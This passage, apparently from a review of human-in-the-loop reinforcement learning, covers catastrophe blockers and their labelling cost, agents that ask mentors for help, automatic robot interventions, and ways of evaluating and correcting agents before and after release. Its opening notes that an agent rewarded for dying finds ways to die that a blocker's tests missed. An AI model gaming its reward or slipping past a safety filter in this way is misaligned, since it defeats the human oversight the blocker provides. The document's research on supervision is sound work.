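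Testing the blocker on held-out examples gives limited reassurance. By a standard statistical rule, a blocker that stops all 100 catastrophes in a test could still miss up to about 3% of similar ones. An agent that gains reward by dying will also tend to find ways to die that differ from those in the test.

### The cost of the labels

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed to train a blocker as

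C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophes the blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the person sees for each catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120. The person's total time is 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

The supervisor needed so little time because a new agent keeps trying to enter the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid it, and ρ rose to about 100,000. The rule was as simple as keeping a paddle away from the bottom of the screen, but if the team had started with an agent that was already this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 seconds. That is about 110 days of watching around the clock, or more than 330 working days of eight hours.

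Catastrophes that are hard to reach also increase the supervisor's work. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the rooms with ledges it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year.

The formula also shows how to reduce the supervisor's work. Quicker judgements could reduce it by a factor of eight at most, since the researchers assume that people need at least 0.1 seconds per judgement. A classifier that learned from half as many catastrophes would halve the work. The largest reductions would come from lowering ρ, for example by using an agent that seeks out catastrophes early, perhaps after practising this in simulation. The supervisor could also take a break whenever the agent is far from danger. For the same reason, it is usually better to start recording vetoes before an agent behaves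 well, provided that a person can reliably block its early mistakes.

### Vetoes that work with any algorithm

The blocker works with different agents because it acts outside them. Two of its developers had already explored this idea in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The paper describes a "protocol program" that sits between an agent and its environment. The program can change the actions that reach the environment, and the states and rewards that reach the agent. It needs no information about how the agent learns, so it works with both on-policy and off-policy algorithms.

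In one example, an agent on a grid tries to step into a lava pit. The program blocks the move and returns the agent's current square as the next state, with a reward of −200 or lower. The agent has no sign that a person was involved and learns from the penalty as it would from any other reward. The program saves the blocked move in a table. Once the agent has tried each catastrophic move, the table is complete and the person can "retire". Tasks with too many states for a table need a classifier instead, such as the blocker.

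The person's knowledge can be rough. Suppose they can estimate the value of every action to within β, and the program blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state. This never blocks the best action, because its estimate is at most β too low and the highest estimate is at most β too high. An allowed action can be up to 4β worse than the best one, which is the 2β margin plus an error of up to β in each of the two estimates.

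On the lava grid, the goal is worth 1 and a lava pit −200. A person whose estimates may be wrong by 5 couldn't guide the agent to the goal, because all the safe moves would fall within that margin, but they could still keep the agent out of the lava. The bound applies to each action separately, so small losses can add up over a run.

Abel and colleagues tested the method in two games, using programs instead of people to block the agents' actions because real supervision would have taken too much work and slowed the training. The first was Catcher, a simple game like Pong, to which they added a large penalty for moving the paddle too fast. By the end of training, unprotected agents played almost as well as those that the program kept below the speed limit, but their total return over the whole of training was about five times worse. In the second, a taxi game, agents learned faster when the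 program stopped them from dropping passengers anywhere but at their destination. These tests show that agents can learn well while something blocks their actions, but not that people would block the right ones.

### Agents that ask for help

A supervisor who vetoes actions has to watch for danger. If the agent can recognise when it needs help, the supervisor only has to answer. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyses mathematically when this can work if some mistakes are irreversible. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. This is demanding because an agent that is 99.9% safe at each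 step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

The mentor must always be available and follow a fixed policy. The policy doesn't have to be perfect, but the guarantee only makes the agent about as safe as the mentor. Similar situations must also call for similar actions. Formally, if the agent copies what the mentor would do in a situation at distance D from the present one, its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step falls by at most L × D, where L is a constant. Finally, the mentor's policy must belong to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. (For one definition of "simple enough", the situations must also be partly random, so that an adversary can't choose them exactly.)

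Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a long enough run, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own right answer. The agent can't ask about most of them, so it has to guess.

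When the policy to learn is simpler, the agent keeps a set of candidate policies and gives more weight to those that agree with the mentor's answers. At occasional random steps, it asks the mentor and uses the answer to update the weights. At other steps, it picks a candidate policy at random, favoring those with more weight. If the mentor has already chosen the action this policy proposes in a similar enough situation, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent asks the mentor. The weighting keeps wrong actions rare, and the similarity check limits their harm because the agent can only take a wrong action in a situation close to one where that action was right.

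As runs get longer, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. The total number of questions still grows, but the share of steps on which the agent asks one approaches zero. Questions become rarer because each answer also applies to similar situations, and a limited range of situations eventually contains few unfamiliar ones.

The guaranteed decline can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe each situation and a run lasts T steps, the upper limit on the share of steps with a question shrinks roughly in proportion to

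T^(−1/(4n + 2))

Halving this share requires a run 64 times as long when n = 1 and about four trillion times as long when n = 10. A robot's camera image contains thousands of numbers, although a good summary might need far fewer. The formula gives a worst-case limit, so a real agent may ask much less often. The theorem shows that an agent can become self-sufficient without trying dangerous actions, but it is little use for planning a supervisor's working hours.

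This first result compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations, so it does not cover actions that lead to worse situations later. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended it to reinforcement learning in which some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. In their example, one action leads to high reward forever ("Heaven") and another to low reward forever ("Hell"), and the agent isn't told which is which. Under some earlier theories, an agent that chose Hell would count as successful, because it could not have done better from then on. The new theorem compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state. The average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both approach zero.

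Both theorems assume that the answer arrives before the agent has to act. If the agent needs answers within a second, the supervisor must stay on duty even when there are no questions. For tasks that can wait, Saunders and colleagues suggest delaying any action that might lead somewhere new until a person has had time to examine it. They add that a system that decides when to call a person must never overlook a new kind of catastrophe, and the failure in Road Runner shows how hard that is.

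*Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) describes a practical system in which a robot has a digital twin, a virtual copy on which failed attempts can't damage anything. The operator records demonstrations only when the twin detects a failure, and doesn't have to program, reset or watch the robot during training. In a test with one operator, recording a complete set of demonstrations scored 60.8 on the raw TLX workload questionnaire. A partial set, which took less time and fewer attempts, scored 46.7. One person's scores from one hour prove little, but they suggest that infrequent work can still be demanding.

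### Automatic interventions

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, June 2026) reports that operators in robot training spend most of their effort on robots that are safe but making no progress. The paper's system detects this lack of progress and tries to get the robot moving again.

A neural network learns from recordings of successful and failed runs to estimate progress as a value V between 0 and 1. The system compares the rise in V at each step with a minimum target of 0.005. It adds up the shortfalls over the last eight steps, with more weight on recent ones, and multiplies the total by 1 − V to get a score. If V is stuck at 0.3, the score is about 0.7 × 0.005 × 5.7 = 0.02, where 5.7 is the sum of the weights. If V is near 0.3 but rising by 0.01 per step, the score is about −0.02. The system takes over when it predicts that this score will be zero or more. It then searches a memory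 of past runs for a similar situation, picks the better state that the robot reached afterwards, and uses a separate policy to steer towards it.

On five tasks with a real robot arm, average success was 88%, compared with 81% for HIL-SERL alone. The operator controlled 14.6% of the training steps instead of 34.3%, a 57% reduction. The difference in success could be due to chance, since each method had only 100 test runs. The reduction in human control is more convincing because it was close to half or more in every task.

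AutoSERL, which Liu, Yu and colleagues presented in July 2026, uses simple geometric rules and a single demonstration. During training, a window slides along the demonstrated path. If the gripper strays more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point in the window, the system moves it back to the path, unless that point lies behind the gripper. If the gripper makes no progress for 20 steps near the object, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the agent completes a run with fewer than ten interventions, the system stops intervening permanently.

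The table shows how many minutes of training each method needed before the agent succeeded in 50 out of 50 tests:

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 | 6 |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 | 8 |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 | 48 |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 | 60 |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 | 70 |
| Opening a drawer | 45 | 45 |

AutoSERL was at least as fast on five of the six tasks, with one demonstration instead of 20 and nobody at the joystick. The agent could also improve on a clumsy demonstration, learning to insert the plug in 54 steps after a recording that took 99. The conditions were favourable, however, because every run started from the same position.

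The Nanyang group introduced its next system, UniIntervene++, in October. The original UniIntervene learns when and how to intervene before training starts, and doesn't adjust as the agent improves. UniIntervene++ learns during training which of three controllers should move the robot: the agent's own policy, a correction towards a demonstrated path, or a task-specific program that combines basic movements using estimates of where the objects are. The system receives a small penalty for using either kind of help and regularly leaves the agent to work alone. As the robot learned to move a ring, the agent's share of control rose from 36% to 91% and its success rate rose from 0% to 88%.

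The group compared all four methods on five tasks, with 300 test runs for each method:

| Method | Average success | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

AutoSERL did not match HIL-SERL here and sometimes needed a person. In one run, the gripper closed without the ring in it. AutoSERL returned the gripper to the demonstrated path but did not reopen it, so the robot went through the rest of the movement with an empty gripper. A single successful demonstration does not show how to recover from such a failure. The original UniIntervene no longer had a higher success rate than HIL-SERL but still needed much less human control.

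The savings also depend on how readily the operator steps in under HIL-SERL. On the whiteboard-wiping task, the operator controlled 30.5% of HIL-SERL's training steps in the group's June paper and 63.1% in its October paper. A company whose operators already intervene sparingly should expect to save less.

A supervisor may still have to stay even when the intervention rate is low. UniIntervene++ trained on the ring task for 131 minutes, and the operator controlled the robot for only about 24 seconds, but someone had to be ready to take over the rest of the time. AutoSERL removes the live corrections, but people still marked the successes by hand.

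All three systems move some of the human work to before training:

| System | What people prepare in advance | What people still do during training |
|---|---|---|
| UniIntervene | Demonstrations and recordings of successful and failed runs, from which the system builds a memory of 120 to 240 recoveries per task | Take over in rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures |
| AutoSERL | One demonstration, two recovery points on it, and suitable thresholds | Mark successes |
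| UniIntervene++ | Demonstrations, a program structured for the task, and a way to estimate object positions | Take over when safety requires it |

This preparation can be essential. When the researchers removed the task program from UniIntervene++, the agents failed every test on both tasks examined, as did agents with no help. Without the correction towards a demonstrated path, the agents still succeeded about half the time. Engineers who can write such a program have already solved part of the task, so any comparison with a human supervisor should include the hours they spent writing it.

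### How much help to give

Once help is automatic, giving more of it takes little extra effort, but more is not always better. Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied the amount of advice in a simulation where drones defended a restricted area against attacking drones. An expert's advice, in the form of actions and rewards, was available for none, 10%, 20% or 100% of the learning process. Training lasted 1,000 trials, and the researchers repeated it ten times to see how much the results varied.

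With 10% advice, the drones learned faster and won more often than with none. With 20%, they did better still and their results varied less. With 100%, they only imitated the expert and did poorly in test situations that differed from their training. Arabneydi and colleagues attribute this to the drones having no chance to explore.

Too little and too much advice both hurt, and the best amount may lie between 20% and 100%, a wide range that the experiment did not test. The "expert" was a pair of computer models, a hand-written algorithm and a trained agent, so doubling their advice cost almost nothing. A team that pays people for advice should stop sooner, when another hour of it no longer improves the agent enough to justify the wages.

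The AutoSERL experiments support this and also test intermediate amounts of intervention. In the plug task, agents learned best when the system intervened at a distance of 2 centimetres from the path. At half a centimetre it interrupted too often for the agent to explore, and at 4 centimetres it helped too little. When the system never stopped intervening in the drawer task, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined. A rule that ended the interventions too early also gave worse results.

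The amount of help should therefore fall as the agent improves, which a fixed percentage does not allow. UniIntervene++ adjusts the amount by testing the agent alone. The agent passes if it makes enough progress without straying too far from the demonstrated path. After several passes in a row, the system lengthens the periods without help, and it shortens them again if the agent strays or a safety problem occurs.

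## Judging a trained agent before release

An agent that finishes its training task without help may still be unfit for use. Retzlaff and colleagues describe an evaluation phase in which developers and domain experts decide whether to release the agent, train it further or redefine the task. Each group can find faults that the other would miss.

### Who can find which faults

If Retzlaff and colleagues' forestry robot froze whenever the operator entered a target outside the map, a developer could find and fix the fault without knowing anything about forests. If it instead reached every target but drove over young trees on the way, the logs would show no failures, and only someone who knows forestry would notice the problem.

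Some faults take both kinds of knowledge to find. One example is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that happened to accompany the right answer in training. Retzlaff and colleagues mention a program that should have learned the signs of pneumonia in X-rays but instead learned to recognise a hospital's mark on the image. The robot might identify spruces by the tags foresters had attached to them. A forester would know about the tags, and a developer could test whether the robot depends on them.

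How to fix a fault depends partly on its cause. If the robot gets stuck in snow because it never practised in snow, it needs more training. If it drives over young trees because the reward doesn't penalise this, more training with the same reward won't help, and the team has to redefine the task.

It is less clear who makes the final decision. Retzlaff and colleagues assign it to developers and project owners, but also write that the domain expert must decide whether the policy is ready. A project should agree in advance on who decides and on what counts as a good agent, which depends on the agent's purpose. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), a Pac-Man agent that avoided ghosts survived about nine times as long as one that hunted them, but scored less than half as many points.

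### Choosing which runs to watch

The most direct check is to watch the agent work. Most of a run is uneventful, though, and an evaluator who watches from the start until time runs out may never see a difficult moment. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, developed a program that picks the clips. It rates the importance of each state s as

I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the agent's own estimate of the return after action a. Suppose the forestry robot reaches a fork and values the two paths at 0.80 and 0.78. The importance is 0.02, because either choice will do. At the edge of a steep bank, it values turning away at 0.80 and driving on at 0.10, so the importance is 0.70. The program runs 50 simulations and keeps five short clips around the most important states. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, also avoids clips that resemble each other.

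Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Pac-Man agents of different ability. Participants saw summaries of two agents and chose one to play for them, with a bonus for picking the better player. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. Someone who would be right half the time with clips from the start of play would be right about 92% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS, and someone who would be right half the time with random clips would be right about 70% of the time. In a second experiment, with 48 people, the odds were 3.1 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with random clips.

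Clips from the start were especially misleading when participants compared the best agent with the worst, possibly because the best agent took more risks early on. Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. When people in the first experiment compared the best agent with the middle one, they chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but felt no more confident.

The method relies on the agent's own estimates, so it can miss dangers the agent has not learned. If the robot has not learned that the bank is dangerous, it may value driving on at 0.78. The importance then falls to 0.02, and the summary leaves out the bank. Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may fail to recognise the states people care about. A forester should therefore add scenes of their own choosing to the summary.

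Viewers also differ in what they infer from the same clips. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) found in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* that people infer the rest of a policy differently depending on the context, and that summaries can work better when they match the viewer's way of reasoning.

Separate summaries are less suited to comparing two agents. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that agents of very different ability may act alike in the states both rate as important, and proposes showing where they disagree. *Assessing Policy Updates* tested a similar idea with 280 people. Over five rounds, they corrected an agent that collected coloured balls and had to avoid lava, and most then chose between the old policy and an updated one. Participants who saw both policies on the board they had just corrected recognised 42.0% of the harmful updates,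 compared with 72.7% for those who saw the board where the two policies' scores differed most. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw.

The program in this study used the true score to find the most revealing board, so it could also have judged the update by itself. A project that needs human judgement often has no such score and would have to look for differences in behaviour instead, which may be less informative.

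### What a saliency map leaves open

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affect the agent's choice. One common method blurs a small region, measures how much the network's output changes, and repeats this across the image. If the map highlights a fallen trunk in front of the forestry robot, the robot may be reacting to the trunk's shadow or to bark of a certain colour, which an evaluator could mistake for recognising obstacles.

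Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents that researchers had based on saliency maps. Only three came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three explanations of this kind by changing the state of a game and redrawing the map.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Saliency maps often highlight a tunnel through the bricks, which fits the popular idea that agents learn to aim for tunnels. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the whole brick pattern sideways, the highlighting faded when the pattern moved left and grew stronger when it moved right, so the tunnel alone could not explain it.

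In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency map highlighted the score on the screen. Altering the displayed score in four ways made the agent play worse by different amounts, while the highlighting stayed much the same. The map therefore correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how it affected the agent's play. Measurements over 1,000 frames also showed at most a weak and inconsistent relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and how strongly it was highlighted, although nearby enemies had seemed to stand out more.

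Saliency maps can still help an evaluator decide what to test. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), non-experts watched a Breakout agent that had learned to rely on hint pixels added to the screen. From video alone, 67.7% thought it mainly used the ball, but with saliency maps the same share said it was attending to the hints. An evaluator of the forestry robot could use a map to guess what the robot relies on, then move the trunk or remove its shadow in a simulator to see whether the robot changes course.

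### Counterfactuals, rules and the problem of size

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for the agent to act differently, for example "if the trunk were 20 centimetres lower, the robot would drive over it". Such an explanation is easy to understand and check, but it covers only one situation. Retzlaff and colleagues note that complex models require many such explanations.

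Extracted rules are meant to cover the whole policy. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, ran trained agents for 1,000 episodes, recorded what they did in each state, and fitted simpler models to the records. One type was a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. In Ms. Pac-Man, the trees earned almost exactly the same return as two of the original agents. (The third agent only ever took one action, so matching it proved nothing.)

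Someone who approves an agent by reading a decision tree that usually agrees with it is approving a different policy, and the two can behave very differently. In a spacecraft-landing game, one tree chose the same action as the agent in 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return. Another simple model agreed less often, in 73.0% of states, but earned almost twice the agent's return. The agreement rate counts every state equally, even though one wrong move near the ground can cause a crash. Disagreements also add up. If they were independent, a tree with 78% agreement would match the agent for ten steps in a row only about 8% of the time.

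Decision trees get harder to check as they grow. A tree with three yes-or-no questions before each action has at most eight endings, while one with ten can have 1,024. Pruning makes the tree readable again but may remove the rare cases that matter most for safety. Retzlaff and colleagues describe the same problem with policies written as code, since a person can check ten blocks but will struggle with a hundred. Explaining single actions doesn't avoid the problem. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that agents often take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal.

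The inputs also become hard to interpret. In the landing game, the rules refer to speed, angle and contact with the ground. In Ms. Pac-Man, a neural network first reduces the screen to 16 numbers, and a typical rule checks whether feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. A person can follow every step of such a rule without knowing what the agent is reacting to. A forester could use rules about slope and distance, but not rules about numbered features with no clear meaning.

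### Do people judge agents better with explanations?

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested 124 people with no training in AI. At 14 points in a simple strategy game, participants predicted which of four objects the agent would attack. They then saw its choice, with saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. The bars split the expected reward by source, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one.

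At the end, people who received both explanations described the agent's reasoning significantly better than those who received neither. They did not predict its moves better overall, and at three of the 14 points they did worst while the group without explanations did best. They also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups combined. Retzlaff and colleagues cite a later version of this study to support the claim that bar charts add mental load for people without a scientific background. In the 2019 results, the overload was associated with getting both explanations at once.

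The reward bars did reveal a fault in the agent. Eight participants noticed that it greatly overestimated the risk of harming its allies, and all eight had seen the bars. The agent had learned with Sarsa, so its estimates included the random attacks on allies that it made while exploring.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could tell what an agent was trying to do, which is closer to what a release decision depends on. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents with four different goals, including losing lives. A hundred people saw game screens with an explanation and picked the agent's goal from the four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

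| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when "very confident" | Self-rated understanding, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but the sentence helped them do little better than guessing. The reward forecast helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose lives, because only that agent had negative rewards. The video of the agent's behaviour was clearly the most helpful, though it is close to simply watching the agent. The saliency map came last, but that result calls for some caution because it was the only method that members of the research team had not helped to develop.

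Explanations can help more when they directly answer the question being asked. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about how several agents coordinated their tasks, and they did better with a summary of the joint behaviour than with a separate chart for each agent. The separate charts could mislead because each agent's most likely sequence of tasks may not match what the group usually does together.

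### When an explanation is worth having

Retzlaff and colleagues consider explanations critical to successful real applications and recommend them in all four phases. They accept that explanations won't reveal every error, and warn that saliency maps can create false trust. Yet they cite a paper by Atrey and colleagues as an example of visual explanations that would help at this stage, even though that paper argues against relying on saliency maps.

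Critics object that explanations make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found this in a task where people answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction, then its explanation. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 48.8%, but the gain came from the prediction, and the explanation raised only people's confidence.

This doesn't always happen. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence was 5.78 and 5.70 out of 7 with two kinds of explanation and 5.78 without any. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals, found that short answers to "why this and not that?" increased trust. In some scenarios, full explanations left people less confident than no explanation did. None of these three studies used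 reinforcement learning, so they are better evidence of how people respond to explanations than of how well any particular explanation of a learned policy works.

The studies of learned policies suggest that explanations help evaluators find the cause of odd behaviour, as with the hint pixels and the exaggerated risk to allies. The critics' view is better supported when people have to infer an agent's long-term behaviour from an explanation of one action. A release decision depends mainly on long-term behaviour, so evaluators should base it on what the agent does in tests and use explanations to investigate failures. They should also check whether an explanation improves people's answers, because asking people whether it helped reveals little.

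### Tests for the forestry robot

In HIGHLIGHTS and *Assessing Policy Updates*, a program searches for revealing situations and a person judges what happens in them. A team can divide the forestry robot's tests the same way. The list below follows suggestions by Retzlaff and colleagues, but its details are invented.

| Test | What a program does | What a person judges |
|---|---|---|
| New conditions | Runs 300 trips in unfamiliar forest types, terrain and weather, and counts failures | Whether the routes suit each forest |
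| Long shifts | Sets 50 tasks in a row, where training had ten, and compares early and late failure rates | Whether the work gets worse in ways the program doesn't measure |
| Unreachable target | Places the target across a river and checks that the robot stops and reports a problem | Whether it waits in a sensible place |
| Malformed input | Deletes or scrambles coordinates and checks that the robot rejects them | Whether an operator would understand the error message |
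| Hazards | Adds trunks, soft ground and bystanders, and measures how close the robot gets | How much distance is enough |
| Shortcuts | Removes tags from trees and checks that the species answers stay the same | Which details should make no difference |
| Blind spots | Compares the robot's uncertainty estimates with its actual failures | Which weaknesses rule out release |
| New version | Runs the old and new policies on the same scenes and finds the largest differences | Which behaviour is better |

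If the robot completes all 300 trips in the first test, its true failure rate in similar conditions is probably no higher than about 1%. At half an hour per trip, a person would need 150 hours to watch them all, so a program has to do the counting. The program can run the trips in a simulator, and the team can repeat a smaller number in a real forest with someone ready to stop the robot.

A robot that succeeds at 99% of tasks will complete ten in a row about 90% of the time, but 50 in a row only about 61% of the time. A failed shift therefore doesn't prove that the robot gets worse over time, so the program compares early and late failure rates.

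Numbers alone may not explain why an agent failed. *MyoInteract* (2026) describes a small study in which people judged trained agents from videos, success rates and reward values. One participant asked for a way to link the numbers to the behaviour on screen. For the forestry robot, the program could save a video of each failed trip. The developer and the forester can then watch the video together, form an explanation and test it by changing the scene.

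The team should set the pass marks before seeing any results, and run the whole list again after each round of training, because an agent can lose skills. It should also keep some scenes back for the final test. If the team retrains the robot until it passes a list it has already seen, a pass is only weak evidence of how it will do in other forests.

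## Human help and user feedback after release

Retzlaff and colleagues list the options developers have for deploying an agent that has passed its tests: freeze the policy, let it keep learning, or retrain it. A frozen policy's test results stay valid while conditions stay the same, but someone has to notice when conditions change, and users have to work around any faults in the meantime. An agent that learns continuously can adapt quickly, but every update produces an untested policy. Such an agent needs a steady supply of rewards or corrections, frequent automatic tests, and someone who can restore an earlier version. If developers retrain the agent at intervals, it uses a fixed policy between updates while the system records its runs. People label or correct some of these runs, and the team tests each new version before it replaces the old one.

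The robots and the chatbot described below were all retrained in rounds, so their results provide little evidence about agents that learn continuously. People can also help a released agent without training it, by supplying a fact it needs for its current task.

### Why a strong agent may still need a person

Suppose the forestry robot has to pass a fallen tree on the left or the right. The ground is too soft on one side, equally likely to be either, and the robot's sensors can't tell which. The robot will choose the firm side only 50% of the time, however long it trains. An operator who roughly remembers where water collects picks the firm side 70% of the time, so a robot that follows the operator's choice also reaches 70%.

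If the operator is right only 30% of the time, perhaps because the map on their screen is mirrored, a robot with an accurate estimate of that rate can take the opposite side and still be right 70% of the time. In this example, the operator's choice is useless only if it is right exactly half the time.

Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, prove a general version of this. An agent that considers a person's intended action always does at least as well as one that doesn't, provided each follows the best policy available to it. This is because the agent can ignore the person's advice.

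Their example is a simulated physician who decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. The right choice depends on the patient's hormone level, mood and economic circumstances. The physician knows all three, but for privacy reasons the agent sees only the hormone level. At a low level, either treatment leaves the patient healthy 55% of the time on average, so the agent has little basis for choosing, even though it knows all the probabilities. The physician's own choices succeed only 25% of the time, and the opposite choices 85%. The best policy is therefore always to do the opposite of what the physician intends. These are the total health scores over a long simulation:

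| Who decides | Total score |
|---|---|
| Physician alone | 4,649 |
| Random choice | 12,147 |
| Agent alone | 12,162 |
| Agent that considers the physician's choice | 19,650 |

Advice takes up the physician's time, so Zhang and Bareinboim also limited how often the agent could use it. The agent scored 13,023, 15,580 and 18,736 when advice was available for at most 10%, 50% and 90% of the running time, respectively. The gain grew roughly in proportion to the amount of advice because no visit is a better time to ask than any other. The hidden facts are new at every visit and matter equally at both hormone levels.

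In most jobs an agent is more certain at some moments than at others, and can save its questions for the uncertain ones. Suppose a new sensor makes the forestry robot 80% sure that the left side is firm. The operator, who is still correct 70% of the time and judges independently, says the right side is firm. That lowers the robot's confidence in the left side to about 63%, so left is still the better choice. The operator's answer can change the robot's decision only if the robot is less than 70% sure before asking.

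Advice also adds nothing if it depends only on what the agent can already observe, as Zhang and Bareinboim show. The agent also has to know how the person's choices relate to the hidden facts. If someone repairs the mirrored map and the operator's accuracy rises to 70%, a robot that still does the opposite of what the operator says will be right only 30% of the time. Real operators who notice that the robot always reverses their choice may also start naming the wrong side on purpose.

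### Robots that learn from corrections at work

Some human advice helps only with the problem at hand, but a recorded correction can improve the next version of the policy. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system that uses corrections this way. A robot arm starts work with a policy trained on 30 to 80 demonstrations. An operator watches and takes over when something goes wrong, so the arm completes the task every time. Meanwhile, the system trains the next policy on what it has recorded so far.

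Sirius imitates these recordings but weights them so that corrections count for half of the training data, however few there are. The 15 robot actions before each takeover get zero weight, because the operator took about two seconds to react and the robot was probably already going wrong during that time. The policy learns without a reward. When the team tried a standard reinforcement learning method on the same recordings, it did much worse, even with extra rewards for corrections and penalties for the steps before them. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the data, because every run ends in success thanks to the operator and a critic needs some failures to learn from.

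The team tested Sirius on two simulated tasks and two real ones, inserting gears and packing coffee pods, over three rounds of work and retraining. Each round lasted until the operator had controlled a third as many steps as the original demonstrations contained, so the three rounds together took about as much steering as the demonstrations. Without help, the final policies' success rates were 27% higher on the real tasks and 8% higher in simulation than those of the best earlier methods, and the operator's share of the steps fell from round to round. The real-robot result comes from one operator per task and 32 trials of one trained policy per method. The operator had to watch the robot constantly.

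*ARMADA* (2025) describes a robot that detects its own failures and calls a person. Over two rounds of retraining, its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. Part of the difference arose because ARMADA's rate started higher, which left more room for it to fall. The detector also has to be updated along with the policy, since a new policy may fail in new ways. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), which extends Sirius to 12 simulated and 10 real tasks, therefore retrains both after each round.

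The company Physical Intelligence combined corrections with a reward in *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), which trained a large general-purpose robot model to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. People label each run as a success or a failure, and a second model learns from these labels to predict how many steps remain until success. Much as in ROVE, the system uses these predictions to mark each action as good or bad, trains the policy on all the actions, and prompts it to produce good ones during deployment. The policy can therefore learn from failed runs, which Sirius did not have.

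Corrections always count as good, on the assumption that experts correct well. The takeovers that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded suggest that this is risky.

Compared with training the same model only on demonstrations of the task, adding practice on the robot more than doubled successful runs per hour for espresso and for a varied load of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Box assembly took two rounds, each with 600 unaided runs and 360 in which an operator made corrections. Boxes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. If every run took ten minutes, the time limit in the tests, the 720 runs with corrections alone would have occupied an operator for 120 hours. People also had to judge the outcome of all 1,920 runs and reset the scene.

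It is unclear how much the corrections contributed, because the same task wasn't tested without them. On an easier task, folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 unaided runs raised successes per hour by 50%. In another test without corrections, the robot learned to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up and succeeded in 97% of trials. Amin and colleagues see corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and help the robot find new solutions, and they leave finer points such as speed to practice. A company whose robot already succeeds fairly often might therefore do better to pay people to label more unaided runs than to pay them to correct the robot.

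### Computer agents that ask their users

An agent that books trips or sends emails often lacks facts that only its user knows, such as a budget or a preferred airline. It can ask the user for them, and its developers can measure whether the answers help.

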